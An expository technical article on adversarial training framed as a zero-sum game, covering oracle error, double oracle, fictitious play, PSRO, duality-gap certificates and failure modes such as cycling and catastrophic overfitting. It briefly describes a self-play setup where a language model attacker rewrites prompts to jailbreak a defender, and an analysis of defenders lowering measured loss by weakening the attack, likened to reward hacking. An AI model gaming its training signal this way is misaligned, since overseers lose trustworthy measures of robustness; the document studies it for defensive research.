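# Training against approximate best responses in zero-sum games: convergence, budgets and when training stops being adversarial

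## The game, the training loop and what can go wrong

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making machine-learning systems robust to inputs chosen to make them fail. Developers search for an input on which the current system fails, train the system on what they find, and then repeat the search on the retrained system. The method is best known from image recognition, but developers now also use versions of it for game-playing programs and language models. Researchers can model the process as a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender, in which whatever one gains the other loses. For some versions of the training loop, they have proved that enough rounds produce a defender against which no attacker can do much. The simplest proofs assume that each search finds the best possible attack. Real searches can miss it because they take only a few gradient steps or stop when the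 computing time runs out, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### Two examples

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem for an image classifier as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for an image and y for its correct label. The loss L is high when the classifier gets the image wrong. The attacker picks δ, a change to the image, from a permitted set S, typically all changes that move no pixel by more than some small amount. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's, and for a deep network nobody can solve either exactly. The attack that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which works out the direction in which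 changing each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel the full permitted distance that way in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, recomputes the direction after each one, and brings δ back into S if a step takes it outside.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets up a game in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt, which may be harmful or harmless, and the defender answers it. A reward model (a separate network that grades answers) then gives the prompt and answer a score between −1 and 1. The defender is trained to raise this score and the attacker to lower it. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request, because otherwise the defender could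 win by refusing everything.

Their theoretical argument assumes that a bare refusal always scores zero. The defender can therefore guarantee itself at least zero by refusing, and at equilibrium no prompt can push its score below that. Their actual training is not quite zero-sum, because both players receive a bonus for correct formatting and the attacker receives another for keeping the seed's original intent. *MAGIC* (2026) gives each player a separate reward from the start and uses a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must answer every possible prompt as well as it can, including prompts the attacker never sends.

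### Definitions

The attacker's payoff when attack $a$ is used against defender $d$ is $u(a,d)$. The defender receives $-u(a,d)$, which makes the game zero-sum. In the classifier example, $u$ is the average loss on the altered images, and $a$ is a rule that assigns a change to every image. In the language-model example, $u$ is the negative of the reward model's score.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies. In training it usually amounts to a set of saved models with a weight on each: draw one model at the start of a game and use it until the game ends. When the attacker mixes according to p and the defender according to q, the payoff is the expectation

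$$u(p,q) = \sum_{a,d} p(a)\,q(d)\,u(a,d)$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite zero-sum game

$$\max_p \min_q u(p,q) = \min_q \max_p u(p,q) = v$$

The number v is the value of the game. The attacker can guarantee at least v, the defender can hold the attacker to at most v, and it makes no difference who has to commit first. A pair of mixed strategies that achieves this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) argue in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* that this theorem about finite games also applies to neural networks, because a computer stores parameters to finite precision and so can represent only finitely many networks of a given size. There are still far too many networks to solve the game by listing them.

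A best response to q is an attack that does as well as any attack can against q, and likewise for the defender against p. Some single strategy always qualifies, since a mixture cannot beat the best of its own ingredients. The procedure that looks for a best response is the oracle. If it returns the attack â, the oracle error is

$$\varepsilon = \max_a u(a,q) - u(\hat a,q)$$

For a large network, ε is unknown and can only be judged indirectly, because calculating it requires the maximum that the oracle was supposed to find. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient-based search would not find much better attacks, though they granted that isolated better ones could exist.

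Exploitability measures how much more than the value the best possible opponent gets:

$$\text{expl}(q) = \max_a u(a,q) - v, \qquad \text{expl}(p) = v - \min_d u(p,d)$$

Adding the two gives the duality gap,

$$\text{gap}(p,q) = \max_a u(a,q) - \min_d u(p,d)$$

The value cancels out, so one can compute the gap without knowing v, and the gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. Conventions differ by a factor of two. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, call the sum "NashConv" and note that many authors call it exploitability, whereas Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, halve it. More seriously, both maxima require exact best responses. An approximate oracle gives only a lower bound on the true gap, so a defender tested against a weak attacker can look much less exploitable than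 it is.

### Four training loops

Alternating best responses is the simplest loop. Start from any defender, then:

1. Find a best-response attack against the current defender.
2. Find a best-response defender against that attack.
3. Discard the previous pair and go back to step 1.

The loop keeps only the latest opponent from one round to the next, and it outputs the last model. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) analyse standard adversarial training as this loop in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. This description is inexact in one respect, because practitioners usually train the defender for only a step or so before they recompute the attack.

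Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, keeps everything:

1. Find a best-response attack against the uniform average of all defenders so far.
2. Find a best-response defender against the uniform average of all attacks so far.
3. Add both to the store and go back to step 1.

The output is the average of the stored models, played by drawing one of them for each game. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that this average's exploitability goes to zero in finite zero-sum games, though how quickly is a harder question. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, warns that averaging the models' move probabilities position by position gives a different strategy, because the models reach a given position with different frequencies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that training against the full memory spends many games on old, much weaker opponents,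 which give the learner little signal.

Double oracle keeps every past strategy too, but chooses the weights by solving a small game:

1. Tabulate the payoff of every stored attack against every stored defender.
2. Compute an equilibrium (p, q) of this restricted game.
3. Find a best-response attack against q and a best-response defender against p.
4. If neither improves on the equilibrium, stop and return (p, q). Otherwise add them to the store and go back to step 1.

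An old opponent may get zero weight for many rounds and regain weight when it matters again. If the oracle is exact, the mixture that the algorithm outputs when it stops is an equilibrium of the full game. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which extend double oracle to games too large for exact computation. PSRO estimates the payoff table by simulation and uses reinforcement learning as the oracle. This works because a fixed opponent turns the game into an ordinary single-player learning problem. The same framework covers alternating best responses, which puts all the weight on the newest opponent, and fictitious play, which spreads it evenly.

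Self-play has no best-response step:

1. Play the current attacker against the current defender.
2. Move each player's parameters a small step in the direction that improves its own payoff.
3. Go back to step 1 with the updated pair.

Self-play keeps no record of past opponents beyond what the current parameters retain of them, and it outputs the last model. Researchers use the term loosely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies "self-play" to alternating best responses, while Rudolph and colleagues use "naive self-play" for a single-agent learning algorithm running against itself.

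### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The value of the game is 0, and each player can guarantee it by playing each move with probability 1/3. A strategy that always plays the same move has exploitability 1, because the opponent can win every round by playing the move that beats it.

Alternating best responses can cycle forever, even with a perfect oracle. If the defender starts with rock, the attacker answers with paper, the defender with scissors, the attacker with rock, the defender with paper, the attacker with scissors, and the defender returns to rock. These six exact best responses then repeat. The oracle error is always zero, but the exploitability of the current model stays at 1, the worst possible value.

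Each player's average play is much harder to exploit than its latest move. The player cycles through the three moves in order, so after T moves its counts differ by at most one and each frequency is within 2/(3T) of one third. An opponent who best-responds to that average gains at most 1/T. The loop cycles because each response is computed against only the latest opponent, not because the search for responses fails.

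Running the memoryless loop and averaging the strategies at the end can fail to produce an equilibrium, as a two-by-two game from Schmid shows. The attacker receives 1 if both players choose A, 4 if both choose B, and −2 if they differ. At equilibrium each player chooses A two thirds of the time, and the value is zero. Alternating best responses flip between A and B, so on average each player chooses A only half the time. An attacker can then play B against the averaged defender and gain 1 per game on average. The problem doesn't appear in rock-paper-scissors because the best responses rotate evenly through the three moves, and the equilibrium also plays each move a third of the time.

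In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves, so the responses can differ from those of the memoryless loop. Suppose both players have played rock and then paper. The memoryless loop moves on to scissors, but the best reply to half rock and half paper is paper again. Double oracle starts from rock, adds paper, finds that paper dominates rock in the two-move game, and adds scissors. It then solves the three-move game and stops, with probability one third on each move. Plain gradient self-play does badly here. In the trajectories that *GARIP* (2026) plots, it orbits the edge of the strategy space, although a regularised version spirals in to the equilibrium.

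Balcan and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can cycle in much the same way. The cycle involves weakly predictive features, whose averages are slightly positive in one class and slightly negative in the other, and an attacker who can shift each feature by more than its average. If the classifier gives such a feature positive weight, the best attack swaps the signs of the two averages. A defender that fits the attacked data then gives the feature negative weight, and the next attack restores the original signs. With enough of these features and strong enough regularisation, the weights never settle, even though both sides play exact best responses. The game does have an equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts each weak feature's averages only as far as zero, so the defender has no reason to use the feature.

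In their experiment on telling handwritten zeros from ones, bringing the defender closer to an exact best response made it less robust. They varied how many gradient steps the defender took per round and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. With one step, alternating training did about as well as minimising the worst-case loss directly. Adding one more step lowered its robust accuracy by about 10 points, and adding two lowered it by almost 20.

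### What "budget" means

"Budget" has three meanings in this literature. The perturbation budget is the size of the change an attacker may make, for instance 8/255 of the pixel range. Papers often write it as ε, which is also the symbol for the oracle error. The inner budget is the computation used to find each best response, such as attack steps, training games or queries. The third meaning is the number of outer rounds, or how many times the whole loop repeats.

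Raising the perturbation budget changes the game by giving the attacker more strategies, so the value either stays the same or moves in the attacker's favour. In the experiment on zeros and ones, robust accuracy fell to zero under both training methods once the attacker could change pixel values by 128/255. Raising the inner budget doesn't change the game or its value, but is meant to reduce the oracle error. For example, FGSM and ten-step PGD can have the same pixel limit, but PGD's inner budget is about ten times larger. Adding outer rounds adds opponents but doesn't improve any single search. Total computation is roughly the number of rounds times the inner budget, so developers with a fixed amount of computation can increase one only by reducing the other.

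For a language-model attacker, the closest equivalent to a pixel limit is a restriction on which prompts count, such as the bonus Liu and colleagues give for keeping the seed's intent.

### How the loop fails

In the rock-paper-scissors example, training fails by cycling. The players keep changing, and each beats the opponent it has just faced, but neither becomes less exploitable, even with better search.

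Stalling occurs when the oracle finds no improvement although one exists. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the oracle can find rock and paper but never scissors. Double oracle then stops with both players on paper, where the measured gap is zero but the true gap is 2. Oliehoek and colleagues call such an end point a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium. They developed the concept for generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates fake data and another tries to detect it. The concept applies whatever the reason the search failed, whether a gradient method got stuck at a local optimum or time ran out. They also proved that if each player's oracle is always within ε of a true best response, then neither player can gain more than ε at the stopping point, so the duality gap is at most 2ε. This bound is reassuring only if ε is known. Bighashdel and colleagues repeat a suitably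 modest reading of such a result: "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

In the remaining failure, training is no longer adversarial. The oracle still returns an attack every round and the defender still trains on it, but the attack hardly hurts the defender, while a stronger one under the same rules does. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded an image classifier whose accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while it still resisted the single-step attack used in training. In a stalled loop, the oracle has already found every attack it can. In Pan's case, the same oracle had worked earlier in the run and stopped working because the defender's weights had moved. Both failures look like success from inside the loop, because the training attack also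 does little damage to a robust defender.

Some argue that none of this rules out approximate best responses, because the oracle's errors only add up, so a small error per round leaves a small error at the end. Others argue that a weak attacker changes what the defender learns, so the damage can far exceed what the errors measured during training would suggest. A third group would drop separate best responses and train both players together, with enough regularisation to keep them from cycling.

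## First view: approximate best responses are enough, because their errors add up

Double oracle began with exact best responses. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) used it to plan paths for a robot that an opponent tries to watch with hidden sensors. The robot chooses a path and the opponent chooses where to place the sensors. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the robot's exact best path against any mixture of placements, and the opponent can find its best placement by checking them all. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible placements, double oracle needed 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds. A linear program for the whole game took 8,713 seconds, partly because the machine ran low on memory. McMahan and colleagues proved that double oracle reaches an equilibrium if both players' best responses are exact, but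 they claimed nothing for approximate ones.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced PSRO, gives no theorem to cover its use of reinforcement learning in place of exact oracles. It remarks that approximate responses are easier to compute and that "fictitious play can handle approximations", citing earlier work. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) goes further and states that PSRO is guaranteed to converge to an approximate equilibrium. Its parallel version of PSRO beat every existing program at Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of roughly 10⁵⁰ positions. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves results for approximate responses and concludes that one of these results "essentially authorises the application of optimisation methods" as oracles, including reinforcement learning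 in games as complicated as StarCraft.

On this view, a response whose payoff is ε below the best possible can make the final answer worse by only about ε. Two short derivations show when this is true.

### A certificate for stopping

Suppose double oracle has solved its restricted game and found the mixtures p for the attacker and q for the defender, with payoff $v_r = u(p,q)$. The attacker's oracle returns an attack $\hat a$ against q, and the defender's oracle returns a defence $\hat d$ against p. Developers can measure how much each response gains:

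$$g_a = u(\hat a,q) - v_r, \qquad g_d = v_r - u(p,\hat d)$$

An oracle that finds nothing better can return a strategy from the store, for a gain of zero. Developers can't measure how much each response misses:

$$e_a = \max_a u(a,q) - u(\hat a,q), \qquad e_d = u(p,\hat d) - \min_d u(p,d)$$

Adding the attacker's gain and error cancels $u(\hat a,q)$, and adding the defender's cancels $u(p,\hat d)$. This leaves

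$$\max_a u(a,q) = v_r + g_a + e_a$$

$$\min_d u(p,d) = v_r - g_d - e_d$$

The duality gap is the first line minus the second:

$$\text{gap}(p,q) = g_a + g_d + e_a + e_d$$

If developers know only upper limits on the two errors, the same sum is an upper limit on the gap. The two lines also bracket the value of the full game. By playing q, the defender holds every attacker to the first quantity, and by playing p, the attacker secures at least the second. Therefore

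$$v_r - g_d - e_d \;\le\; v \;\le\; v_r + g_a + e_a$$

For example, suppose the restricted game has value 0.30, the attacker's oracle gains 0.04 with an error of at most 0.05, and the defender's gains 0.01 with an error of at most 0.02. The gap is then at most 0.12, and the value of the full game lies between 0.27 and 0.39. Treating both oracles as exact would give a gap of 0.05 and a value between 0.29 and 0.34, and both could be wrong. McMahan and colleagues used the bounds for exact oracles in their stopping rule. Each round gives an upper and a lower bound on the value, and the loop ends when the two are close enough.

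Only the errors from the last pair of searches add up in the certificate. A poor response in round 3 takes up a place in the store and may add extra rounds, but it doesn't weaken the final guarantee. The derivation also doesn't require p and q to solve the restricted game exactly, so the certificate would still hold for McAleer and colleagues, who solve theirs approximately by fictitious play. Simulation noise adds in the same way. If the estimates of $u(\hat a,q)$ and $u(p,\hat d)$ are each within η of the true values, the bound on the gap grows by 2η.

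Dinh and colleagues' Lemma 2 covers the case in which new responses bring no further gain. If every response is within ε of the best one, double oracle converges to an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. The loop must stop eventually because the game has finitely many strategies, and Oliehoek and colleagues' limit of 2ε on the gap then applies. If ε is 0.02, the final gap is at most 0.04.

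McAleer and colleagues also give a reason to think that exact best responses aren't especially valuable. The best response to a restricted equilibrium generally isn't one of the strategies that the full equilibrium uses. In a symmetric game, however, at least one strategy that the full equilibrium uses and the store lacks will not lose to the restricted equilibrium. The full equilibrium earns at least zero on average against any opponent, and those of its strategies already in the store earn at most zero against the restricted equilibrium, so at least one of the missing strategies must earn zero or more. An oracle that is only guaranteed not to lose could therefore return one of these missing strategies, though it might not, since many useless strategies may also avoid losing.

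### Errors averaged over many rounds

Many training runs never solve a restricted game. They update the defender after each attack, and the guarantee then concerns the average of all the defenders along the way. In round t, let the defender play the mixed strategy $q_t$, and let the attacker answer with $a_t$, whose oracle error against $q_t$ is $\varepsilon_t$. The defender's regret after T rounds is the extra loss it has suffered compared with the best single defence against the same attacks:

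$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,q_t) - \min_d \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,d)$$

Write $\bar q$ for the average of the defender's strategies, $\bar p$ for the average of the attacks, and e for the average of the oracle errors. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_a u(a,\bar q) &\le \frac1T\sum_{t} \max_a u(a,q_t)\\
&= \frac1T\sum_{t} u(a_t,q_t) + e\\
&= \min_d u(\bar p,d) + \frac{R}{T} + e\\
&\le v + \frac{R}{T} + e
\end{aligned}$$

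The first line holds because an attacker who may choose a new attack every round does at least as well as one who must use the same attack throughout. The second line applies the definition of oracle error, and the third the definition of regret. The last holds because no mixture of attacks can guarantee more than the value of the game. Subtracting v from both ends gives

$$\text{expl}(\bar q) \le \frac{R}{T} + e$$

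The multiplicative weights algorithm keeps regret low by giving each available defence a weight and shrinking the weights of those that do badly. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and n defences, its regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln n/2}$. With 1,000 defences and 10,000 rounds, R/T is at most 0.019. If the attacker's average error is 0.03, the exploitability of the average defender is at most 0.049. Running 40,000 rounds lowers the bound to 0.039, but no number of rounds will bring it below 0.03.

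The best argument for oracles that use little compute is that the bound depends only on the average error, so occasional failures add little to it. If an attacker's search fails completely in one round out of a hundred, with an error of 1 each time, the failures add just 0.01 to the bound.

Developers might also use the bound to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between rounds and searches. Assume for illustration that a search of B steps has error $1/\sqrt{B}$, and that a million steps are available. The bound is 0.196 with 100 rounds of 10,000 steps, 0.090 with 1,000 rounds of 1,000 steps, and 0.119 with 10,000 rounds of 100 steps. Under this assumption, the best plan uses many moderately good responses. The conclusion depends on the error falling steadily as the search gets longer, which is hard to check for a neural network.

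Multiplicative weights needs a list of every defence, which rules it out for large games. Dinh and colleagues' online double oracle doesn't need the full list. Each player runs multiplicative weights over a small set of strategies and computes a best response to the opponent's average play since the set last changed. If the response is new, the player adds it to the set and resets the weights. With exact responses, the average regret after T rounds is at most $\sqrt{k\ln k/(2T)}$, where k is the final size of the set. Theorem 6 covers responses with a constant error ε, and its proof adds ε to this bound. With k = 20, 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.05, the average regret is at most 0.055 + 0.05 = 0.105, and it approaches 0.05 or less as the rounds continue. If the opponent's average regret goes to zero, the two players' average strategies approach an ε-equilibrium.

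Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), adapting an earlier theorem in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, note that if the two players have average regrets of ε₁ and ε₂, their average strategies form an (ε₁ + ε₂)-equilibrium. This does not determine how many rounds are needed. Hazan and Koren (2015) proved in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that even with instant, exact oracles, the total running time must, in the worst case, grow roughly with the square root of the number of strategies.

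The poker experiments by Dinh and colleagues are a mild test of approximate responses. The researchers computed exact best responses by searching the whole game tree, and added random noise for the PSRO methods. With random noise, an attack the oracle misses in one round may turn up in the next, whereas a neural network that gets stuck in the same place every time will keep missing the same attack.

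### Fictitious play and errors that never shrink

Fictitious play has no comparable bound on regret, so its convergence needs a separate theorem. In *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, Leslie and Collins (2004) study a process in which each player's strategy in round $n$ moves a fraction $\alpha_n$ of the way towards a response whose error is at most $\varepsilon_n$. They show that play converges to the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, provided that the fractions and errors both shrink to zero and the fractions have an infinite sum, as they do when $\alpha_n = 1/n$. The result also allows for random disturbances that average out.

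The errors can shrink at any rate, whereas an earlier theorem by Van der Genugten required particular sequences. Leslie and Collins compare the process with an idealised one in continuous time, in which both players move steadily towards exact best responses. Once the steps and errors are small enough, the real process follows the ideal one. The theorem applies even to players who see only their own rewards and don't know that they are in a game, provided that their estimates of what each action earns become accurate. This nearly justifies using reinforcement learning, but the result depends heavily on that condition. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

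The theorem doesn't apply to an error that stays constant, and the final gap can then be much larger than the error. One example is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and the attacker wins 1 if the two match and loses 1 if they differ. Let x be the attacker's frequency of heads so far minus its frequency of tails, and let y be the same difference for the defender. The best attack on the defender's average earns |y|, and the best defence holds the attacker's average to −|x|, so the gap is |x| + |y|.

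Exact fictitious play circles the equilibrium at x = y = 0 and slowly closes in on it. During each quarter-turn, the new rounds dilute the old average, and the gap shrinks by about its own square. Suppose each oracle keeps returning its old move until that move is ε worse than the best one. Each late switch then widens the gap by about ε. The two effects balance when the square of the gap equals ε, so the gap settles near $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If ε is 0.01, every response is within 0.01 of the best one, but the gap stays near 0.1. Double oracle with the same oracle error would end with a gap of at most 0.02, so whether errors merely add up depends on the loop as well as the oracle.

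At least this failure is easy to notice. The oracles keep finding gains against the two averages, and the measured part of the certificate stays close to 0.1.

### The guarantee belongs to the mixture

The bounds for double oracle and for low-regret training cover a mixture or an average of models. They don't bound the exploitability of the last model alone, which in rock-paper-scissors is a single move with exploitability 1. The mixture's guarantee also requires the player to draw a new model for each game, after the attacker has committed to an attack. If the attacker can probe the drawn model first, as attackers of a public image classifier often can, they are playing against a single model and the guarantee no longer applies. In Leslie and Collins's process for players who see only their rewards, the strategies themselves converge, rather than only their average, but the process stores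 a probability for every action.

The PSRO paper compared mixtures of models with the newest model in each mixture. The test was laser tag, a game in which two agents score points by hitting each other with light beams. Several pairs of agents were trained in separate runs, using a parallel approximation to PSRO. The paper then measured how much reward agents lost when they faced an opponent from another run instead of their own training partner. On three maps, the full mixtures lost 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% of their reward, while the newest models alone lost 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%. The mixture was clearly better on two maps and slightly worse on the third. None of these opponents was trained to exploit the agent it faced, so the losses understate how much a real best response could reduce the agent's reward.

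The same researchers tested PSRO on Leduc poker, a game with six cards. PSRO's exploitability fell quickly, then levelled off above that of neural fictitious self-play, which trains a separate network to imitate the average of past responses. They suspected the difference came from averaging. PSRO chooses among whole strategies before the game starts, while the imitation network can learn an accurate mixture at positions deep in the game. A constant oracle error would also produce a plateau, and the experiment doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

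### Games with many steps

So far, ε has meant the payoff lost over a whole game. In a game with many moves, an oracle usually estimates how good each position is, and small errors in those estimates can cause a much larger loss in the final payoff.

The standard model is a zero-sum Markov game. At each step both players choose an action, one pays the other a reward, and the game moves to a new state. A reward n steps in the future counts for γⁿ of its face value, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analyse algorithms that alternate between two jobs. One job is to estimate the value of every state, with an error of at most ε. The other is to use those values to solve a small matrix game at each state, with an error of at most ε′. Against a best-responding opponent, the resulting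 strategy eventually falls short of the game's value by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon'$$

For γ = 0.9 this is 180ε + 100ε′. If both errors are 0.01, the loss can reach 2.8. With rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the total reward lies between −10 and 10. For γ = 0.99, the same errors give a bound of 298, but the total lies between −100 and 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

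The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because errors build up in two stages. Repeated estimation can turn an error of ε into one of ε/(1−γ), since each estimate relies on earlier ones. A player who trusts these values may then choose badly at every step, so the loss can reach 2γ/(1−γ) times the error in the values.

Errors in many-step games simply add up if they are measured against the true values. A lemma in *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) shows this for games with a fixed number of steps. If the strategy at each step h is within $\varepsilon_h$ of optimal in the small matrix game built from the correct future values, its loss over the whole game is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_h$. The proof works backwards from the last step, adding each step's error to the total. With ten steps and an error of 0.01 at each, the loss is at most 0.1. In the discounted game with γ = 0.9,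 which has an effective horizon of roughly ten steps, an error of 0.01 in the estimated values alone can cause a loss of up to 1.8. The loss can be larger there because a learning player has to use its own estimates of the future, which are also wrong.

These are worst cases. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies* (Pérolat, Piot and colleagues, 2016) gives better bounds for strategies that may change with time as well as with the state. *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics* (Baudin and Laraki, 2022) proves that versions of fictitious play can reach equilibrium in discounted zero-sum games if the errors vanish. However, *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) contains an early bound of the same general type that is tight, meaning that some games reach it. The paper adds that nobody can in practice compute the quantity this bound depends on for a large game.

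Both derivations above hold in long games, since they use the payoff lost over the whole game. But developers can't infer that loss from a value network's accuracy, because an average error of 0.01 per position is compatible with an oracle error many times larger.

### When the oracle never finds Paper

Suppose that double oracle starts rock-paper-scissors from Rock against Rock, and that neither oracle can find Paper. Each returns Rock, with a gain of 0, so the loop stops with a measured gap of 0. The true gap is 2, because either player could gain 1 by switching to Paper, which would win every game.

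The certificate is still correct. Each oracle returned a response worth 0 when one worth 1 was available, so both errors are 1, and the formula gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. But calculating those errors requires knowing about Paper, and nobody who relies on these oracles does. More rounds won't help, because every round repeats the same two searches. Checking the estimated value of the game wouldn't expose the problem either, because the estimate, 0, is correct.

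Ordinary stopping rules can't detect the problem either. McAleer and colleagues stop training a response once its performance hasn't improved by a set amount within a set time. This rule measures improvement, so an oracle that has settled on Rock and stopped improving satisfies it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find a high-quality best response, especially in complex tasks.

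A loop can also stall when its oracles perfectly solve the wrong problem. McAleer and colleagues add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that earns 2/5 against each of the other three, and run Rectified PSRO, a variant that trains each strategy only against opponents it already beats or ties. Starting from Rock, it finds Paper and Scissors and then stops with an even mixture of the three, because each is already the best response to the opponents assigned to it. The fourth move would earn 2/5 against that mixture. Each oracle therefore has an error of 2/5 when measured against the mixture, and the true gap is 4/5.

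The result is less symmetrical if only the attacker's oracle misses Paper. Start again from Rock against Rock, with an exact oracle for the defender:

1. The defender adds Paper, which beats Rock.
2. The attacker adds Scissors, which beats Paper.
3. The restricted equilibrium now has the defender playing Rock two thirds of the time and Paper one third, and the attacker playing Rock two thirds of the time and Scissors one third. The attacker loses 1/3 per game on average.
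4. The defender's oracle finds no improvement because there is none. The attacker's oracle finds none because it can't find Paper.

The measured gap is 0 again, and by its own records the defender wins 1/3 per game. An attacker playing Paper would beat Rock and tie with Paper, winning 2/3 per game. The attacker's oracle error is 1 and the defender's is 0, and the true gap is 1, as the certificate requires. The defender's own search was perfect throughout, but the defender still ended up playing Rock twice as often as it should because no attacker punished Rock in training.

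## Second view: a weak attacker changes what the defender learns

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the attacker's search had a blind spot from the start, because it could never find Paper. On the second view, training can also create blind spots. An attacker looks for weaknesses by probing the current defender, so a change in the defender can make them harder to find without making the defender safer. If the attacker is weak, such changes may be the easiest way to lower the training loss.

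### From one-step to multi-step attacks

In an early large-scale test, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They trained a classifier on a mix of ordinary photographs and photographs altered by a one-step attack similar to FGSM. With pixel changes of up to 16 levels out of 255, the classifier got 73.9% of the attacked images right, compared with 77.6% without an attack. An ordinary classifier got 29.5% of the attacked images right. When the attack took many small steps under the same pixel limit, the trained classifier's accuracy fell to 1.5% and the ordinary classifier's to 0.7%, so the training gave almost no protection against the stronger attack. They also tried training on the multi-step attack, but it took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suspected that much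 larger models might be necessary.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on FGSM images sometimes did better on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and a single step changes the image so predictably that the classifier can learn to read the label from the change. They recommended attacks that don't use the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack doesn't use the correct label, and argues that it follows naturally from training on one-step attacks.

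Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the ImageNet classifier's loss curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. One-step attacks computed on the classifier itself caused errors on 26.6% of images, compared with 36.3% for attacks computed on a different, undefended network. Attacks computed on the trained classifier were also less effective against undefended networks than attacks computed on an ordinary classifier. This suggests that training had weakened the attack, as well as teaching the classifier to resist it.

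In the same year, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a stronger attack, seven-step PGD, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under 20-step PGD. A network with the same architecture trained on FGSM scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. They advised researchers to train a large network and "use the strongest possible adversary". Size mattered because small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label. They noted that FGSM can be good enough when the limit on pixel changes is small, because the loss is then close to linear and both attacks find similar changes.

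They also objected to testing defences with FGSM alone. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy against FGSM changes of up to 0.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier can tell them apart. We can therefore conclude, without searching for a stronger attack, that the true worst-case accuracy was far below 70%.

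Multi-step training became the standard method, but one-step training remains attractive because it takes less computation, and it still fails in the same way. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-step-trained classifier that finished with 76.62% accuracy against FGSM and zero against ten-step PGD.

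### How a defender can lower its measured loss

Suppose that the attacker always uses the same search procedure with the same inner budget, and let $\hat a(d)$ be the attack it finds against defender d. Write f(d) for the true worst-case loss and e(d) for the oracle error:

$$f(d) = \max_a u(a,d), \qquad e(d) = f(d) - u(\hat a(d),d)$$

The loss that training measures is then

$$u(\hat a(d),d) = f(d) - e(d)$$

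A defender can lower this number by reducing f, which makes it more robust, or by raising e, which makes the attacker's search less effective. The training loss doesn't distinguish between the two. Tramèr and colleagues call a model that minimises the loss by raising e a "degenerate global minimum". They compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective by doing something its designers didn't intend.

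Let d′ be the defender with the lowest measured loss, and d\* the defender with the lowest true worst-case loss. Since d′ has the lowest measured loss,

$$f(d') - e(d') \le f(d^*) - e(d^*)$$

and rearranging gives

$$f(d') - f(d^*) \le e(d') - e(d^*)$$

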